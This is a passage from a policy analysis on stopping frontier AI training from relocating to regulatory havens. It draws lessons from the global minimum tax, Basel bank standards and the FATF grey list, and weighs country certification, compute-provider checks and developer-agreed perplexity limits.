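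The rest of the scheme is harder to copy. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and engineers can measure emissions. Nobody can measure the danger of a training run well enough to price it, and a payment wouldn't undo a catastrophe. An AI version would have to bar entry to the market instead of charging for it.

Steel makers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere, which reduces the charge they pay without reducing emissions. Larkfield could do the same with a carefully trained model for Europe and a carelessly trained one for the haven. And the charge protects European producers only inside Europe. A German steel maker still competes in Brazil against companies that pay nothing for carbon, just as a developer that follows strict rules would compete there against one that doesn't.

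It's too soon to know how well the charge works. Importers won't start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027.

### American pressure on Europe

Most leading developers are American, so an EU condition on frontier models falls mainly on companies whose government objects to it. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burdened American companies. In August he threatened to impose tariffs on countries that kept such rules and to limit exports of American chips to them. When the EU fined Google €2.95 billion that September in a competition case, he threatened a trade investigation.

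In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the United States, objecting to his part in Europe's rules for online platforms. Breton, a former European commissioner, had told Sam Altman that Europe's AI rules weren't negotiable. The American trade office also named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including the AI developer Mistral.

Europe has made some concessions. In a joint statement in August 2025, it promised to work on giving American companies more flexibility under the carbon border charge. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but European companies had also lobbied for a delay, so American pressure doesn't fully explain the proposal. The proposal did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, and the Commission continued to fine American companies under its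 other digital laws.

For AI, the threat over chips is more serious than the threat of tariffs. Europe's power comes from its customers, but they depend on American models, cloud services and chips, and the US government has shown that it can cut off a model within hours. Tariffs would make enforcing the rules more expensive, while losing access to chips could leave Europe unable to build a substitute for the model it had refused.

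A market-access condition is credible only if the government would do without the product. Doing without gets harder as models improve, because a country that excludes the best model also denies it to its own companies, laboratories and cyber defenders. European governments were alarmed to lose Fable for 18 days, and would probably find it difficult to keep a similar model out by choice.

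## Can minimum standards agreed between states close the gap?

A single market can't make a developer accept a worldwide rule if complying would cost the developer more than its customers in that market are worth. Several governments acting together control access to more customers, and some of them may also govern the places a developer would move to. A minimum standard is a level of regulation that a group of states agree not to go below. If the haven joins, Larkfield gains nothing by moving there to escape the agreed rules. If the haven refuses, the other states have to penalize it or go ahead without it.

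### The global minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed that multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country. If one country taxes such a group's profits at only 5 per cent, another country can collect the remaining 10 per cent, so the low rate no longer attracts the group.

Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) explains who gets the 10. The low-tax country can collect it first by adopting a top-up tax. Otherwise the group's home country can collect it, and if the home country doesn't act, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven that doesn't adopt the top-up tax therefore lets other countries collect the money and gets no investment in return.

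Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, find that 14 of 22 tax havens had responded to the global minimum tax by adopting their own top-up tax by 2026. Bermuda, which used to have no corporate income tax, now taxes groups above the threshold at 15 per cent.

The tax deliberately lets a group exclude some profit, based on its payroll and physical assets in a country. If the exclusion is 20 of the 100, the top-up falls from 10 to 8. Koch and colleagues conclude that the tax restrains the shifting of profits on paper much more than it restrains competition for real activity, and that this competition may even intensify. An AI safety floor would need the opposite emphasis, because it would have to reach real laboratories and data centres in the haven.

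The early evidence is encouraging but thin. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* compares multinational groups just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it. According to the OECD (2026), the organisation of mostly rich countries that brokered the deal, the groups covered by the tax paid higher effective rates in 2024 but did not significantly cut investment or jobs. One year is too short to show much about relocation, because a company can hardly plan and build a factory in that time. The OECD also expects profit shifting to fall by 22.6 to 44.6 per cent, but that estimate comes from a model.

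The global minimum tax raised an extra €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, according to Thomas, reporting for Reuters in July 2026. The OECD had projected that it could eventually raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, attributes the shortfall to models that assumed nearly every country would take part. Koch and colleagues find that by 2026 only 41 per cent of the countries in the OECD's negotiating group had adopted a domestic top-up tax, and that the United States, China and India had adopted none of the main rules.

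### The exemption for American companies

President Trump rejected the deal in January 2025. Congress then drafted heavy taxes on investors from countries that used the last of the three collection rules against American companies. It dropped the proposal after France and Germany accepted American terms that June, according to Bruegel. In January 2026, the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* announced the resulting "side by side" arrangement among 147 countries and territories.

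Under this arrangement, other countries can now charge a top-up tax on an American group's low-taxed profits only if the group earns those profits within their borders. Hoekstra (2026), answering for the European Commission, confirms that EU members will charge this tax.

The United States has its own minimum tax of about 14 per cent, but it applies to a group's average rate across all foreign countries. Say an American group earns 100 in the Cayman Islands, untaxed, and 100 in Germany, taxed at 30 per cent. Its average rate is 15 per cent, so it owes almost nothing more at home. The Cayman Islands have no top-up tax, and no other country can collect one. If the group had booked the Cayman profit in Singapore, which has a top-up tax, it could have owed up to 15 there.

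FACT Coalition, a campaign group, regards this averaging as the key difference between the two systems. Bloomberg Tax's *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal* points out that American groups often hold foreign subsidiaries through British companies, and that the deal stops Britain from topping up the tax on those subsidiaries' profits. Bloomberg Government's *US Tax Carveout Is a Good Step Toward Needed Cross-Border Work* argues that there would have been little to collect, because American companies typically pay more than the minimum anyway. That may be true of their average rate, but a company with a high average rate can still have a great deal of untaxed profit in one country.

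The arrangement therefore weakens the floor for American companies where the haven has no top-up tax, and leaves it mostly intact elsewhere. The bigger risk is that havens lose their reason to have a top-up tax. Koch and colleagues found that a country was about 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a domestic top-up tax when the share of its ten largest sources of investment that tax their own companies' low-taxed foreign profits was 10 points higher. A haven that depends on American investors could now abolish its top-up tax for them without another country collecting the money instead. Brazil has already asked about a similar exemption for its own companies.

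An exemption like this would do far more damage to an AI agreement, because American companies make up most of the leading frontier developers but only part of the world's multinationals.

### The Basel standards for banks

Bank regulators agree on minimum capital requirements through the Basel Committee, which can't enforce anything. Each member writes the standards into its own law, and officials from other members review whether it has done this faithfully.

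The first accord began in January 1987, when American and British regulators agreed on a common capital rule and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan's banks had expanded quickly with little capital, and its government had been reluctant to join. By 1988 Japan and nine other countries had accepted a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent. A review for the Committee in 1999 found that large banks in the main member countries had raised their average ratio from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. It could not establish how much of the increase was due to the accord.

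Later standards deal with the branch loophole through reciprocity. When a host country tells banks to hold an extra capital buffer during a lending boom, foreign banks' home regulators must make those banks hold the same buffer against their loans to that country, up to 2.5 per cent. If Britain sets the buffer at 2 per cent, a French bank needs £2 of extra capital for every £100 of ordinary business loans in Britain, whether it lends from London or Paris. The study that put Britain's leakage at about a third used data from before this rule, so it can't show how much leakage reciprocity prevents.

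Members lose little by failing to meet the standards. In 2014 the Committee's reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, but the EU faced no penalty. Members also wait when a large member hesitates. In January 2025 Britain postponed its version of the latest Basel rules to 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. As with the supervisory agreements that left some countries out, a bank can still move risky business to a place that applies the standards loosely.

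### The money-laundering watch list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, judges whole countries. Teams of officials from other governments check whether a country has the recommended laws against money laundering and whether those laws achieve 11 practical outcomes. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" until it fixes them. The worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, go on a blacklist.

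Grey-listing carries no automatic sanctions, but foreign banks respond by asking more questions, charging more or ending the relationship. The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Listed countries often have other problems that put investors off, so the true effect may be smaller. The political scientist Julia Morse has found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries.

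The United Arab Emirates, one of the most likely alternative locations for AI data centres, went on the grey list in March 2022. It stepped up investigations and fines, and came off the list in February 2024. Although it has plenty of its own capital, it apparently cared enough about the list to change its behaviour.

The FATF has been better at getting laws passed than at making them work. Its 2022 report found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier, but that most were much less effective at using them. The FATF also treats powerful countries leniently. American rules on identifying the owners of companies got the lowest grade in 2016, but the FATF never put the United States on its watch list. An AI watch list would face the same problem immediately, because the country most in need of scrutiny would also be the most powerful member.

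### Three designs for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries in much the same way. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers help enforce the rules. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders put forward a third approach, which relies on limits that developers agree among themselves.

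| Design | Who checks | What they measure | What a defector loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | An international body checks governments, and national regulators check developers | Whether a country has adopted the standards and can enforce them | Sales of products that use its AI, and possibly its supply of chips |
| Checks by compute providers | Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon | Who the customer is, whether the job is training, and how much compute it uses | Access to the provider's data centres |
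| Limits agreed between developers | Developers themselves, unless they admit outsiders | How well a model predicts text | Its reputation, unless governments add a penalty |

**Certification** resembles a system that already works in aviation. If the American regulator finds that a country doesn't supervise its airlines to international standards, it can restrict all of that country's airlines. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until 2023. This gave the airlines a strong reason to want their government to improve its supervision.

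Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a country might have to license any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers would have to give their regulator details of a project before training began, so the requirement would also cover models they never meant to sell. Each country's own regulator would deal with its developers, so a country could join without showing its companies' secrets to foreign inspectors.

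Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chain included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. Punishing defectors usually hurts the government that does it, so each government prefers to leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that didn't impose them on a defector would lose its own certificate. They admit that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow, and the arrangement might not survive.

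The import ban would be much harder to operate than the flight restrictions. A customs officer can see which airline owns a plane, but can't tell by looking at a car part whether it was designed with an uncertified model. As more businesses use AI, the ban might cover almost everything a country exports. Controlling chip exports is more practical, because there are few suppliers and governments already license the exports. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, presents exclusion from valuable trade as the main penalty but doesn't settle how far that exclusion should go.

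**Compute providers** already keep billing records and can see how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to detect a large training run and estimate its size, even if the provider can't read the customer's code. A provider could then refuse to run a job that exceeded a cap or lacked a licence.

But it couldn't tell from this information what data the developer used or whether the developer had run a required safety test. These checks are therefore better for enforcing a limit on compute than a duty to take care. A developer could also split a training run between several providers, which would have to share information to notice the split.

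Heim and colleagues worry most about providers with conflicts of interest. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. The researchers suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps licences for the providers themselves. Their plan built on a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. They also warn that many countries would need to take part, since customers could otherwise move their work to a provider under looser rules.

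**Limits agreed between developers** would not need a treaty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as the common measure a week earlier.

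Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the probability rises to one in five. Developers could agree not to go below a set perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is precise, but it may be the wrong measure. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can improve a model at difficult tasks without improving its text prediction.

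An agreement between competitors to hold back a product also invites antitrust claims. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. That theory can make lawyers cautious even if no court accepts it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance. The safest solution would be for a government to impose the limit by law, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring.

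### How many governments would be enough?

The minimum tax needs dozens of countries because a company can record a profit almost anywhere. A minimum standard for frontier training needs fewer, because a handful of countries control the supply of advanced chips. American companies design the chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them with Japanese equipment and materials and machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory.

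These five governments could keep a haven from becoming a frontier site. The United States might be able to do this with fewer partners by using its leverage over foreign manufacturers. But it had to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments before they restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China in 2023. Partners who agree with a rule are also less likely to try to evade it.

Controlling chips is not enough if a government won't regulate its own developers. No minimum standard for training can work without the United States, which has most of the compute and the leading developers. The other four could in theory cut off American data centres, but it's hard to imagine Taiwan trying this, since it relies on American military support.

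Apart from the Netherlands, the EU isn't essential for controlling chips, but its participation would make the minimum standards much more durable, since the EU and the US could probably enforce even a training cap by jointly restricting access to their markets. Britain, Canada and the Gulf states matter because a developer could realistically build there. A workable first group might therefore have about ten members, counting the EU as one.

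### What happens if China stays out?

Minimum standards could prevent most relocation even if China did not agree to them. An American developer that moved to China would probably lose its supply of American chips, and the more plausible havens depend on chips from countries that would be in the agreement.

Minimum standards could reduce displacement. In the earlier example with 30 per cent leakage, Larkfield moved two of its ten training runs to the haven and a rival started an extra one. If the haven adopted the standards, Larkfield would have no reason to move its two runs. If the rival were Chinese, its run would still go ahead, and leakage would be 10 per cent. That would be a large improvement unless the Chinese run were the most dangerous one.

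How much China's absence matters depends on how strict the minimum standards are. Without China, member states could keep requirements for publishing, reporting and audits in place for years, because these barely slow development. They could probably maintain a cap on training only briefly, since Chinese developers are just months behind. They could sustain a three-month approval process before release for longer than a training cap, but not for as long as the reporting and audit requirements.

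The group would also have less leverage over China than over a small haven. China has less to lose from a chip embargo because the United States already restricts its access to the best chips and because it makes some chips of its own. An import ban on everything made with uncertified AI could stop much of the world's trade with China. China can also retaliate, as it showed in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

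The group could instead offer China more chips in return for joining. This would give China a reason to accept inspection, but if it later cheated, it would have more compute than it has now. The group would have to deliver the chips in stages, with inspections before each delivery.

### The case for expecting divergence

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold don't expect a common standard soon. Their article *AI regulation* (2025) models regulation as a game in which governments compete for investment and influence, while companies play them off against each other. Countries could end up tolerating each other's different rules, agreeing on common ones, following the strictest large market or splitting into separate systems. The authors predict "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules for things such as compute and training data and cooperate only where the benefits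 are clear. They expect any harmonisation to form around clubs of countries with similar interests.

They also point out that the haven might be the United States. When they wrote in 2025, the Trump administration was repealing safety rules and promoting the country as a lightly regulated place for AI. Minimum standards agreed among other countries would then have to restrain the country that supplies most of their models and chips.

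Events since then partly support them. The American government has become more willing to intervene, but through its own export controls and a framework it won't explain publicly. But California, New York, Illinois and the EU now impose broadly similar duties to document and report risks, without any treaty. The minimum tax also survived an American withdrawal that could have destroyed it, although keeping it required an exemption. Governments seem more likely to diverge on strict rules than on light ones.

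A minimum standard can also be too low to be effective. Lehman Brothers reported far more capital than the Basel minimum shortly before it collapsed in 2008. Governments that wanted every important country to join an AI agreement might settle for publishing and reporting requirements, which would do little to stop a reckless training run. Officials might then treat the agreement as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

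Another worry is that strict countries will weaken their rules to the minimum once states agree on one. The tax data are somewhat reassuring. Among the 67 countries and territories with corporate tax rates from 15 up to 25 per cent in 2021, 13 had raised their rates by 2025 and 3 had cut them. Among countries that started above 25 per cent, more cut their rates than raised them, but the average fell by less than half a percentage point. Tax havens' average rate rose from 13.3 to 14.6 per cent.

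### Talks between governments in late 2026

No group of governments appears to have agreed a binding minimum standard for training frontier models. The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have mostly produced declarations. The United Nations decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can set rules for developers. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same year, so it may be open to joining an agreement, though it would presumably want a large say in the terms.

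Governments have gone a little further on weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them, and governments haven't decided whether to make them binding. The rules wouldn't cover a company's training runs.

In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Anthropic had called for the option of a pause a few days earlier. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". While that remains American policy, other governments can prepare standards and inspection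 methods, but they can't impose minimum standards on most of the world's frontier training.
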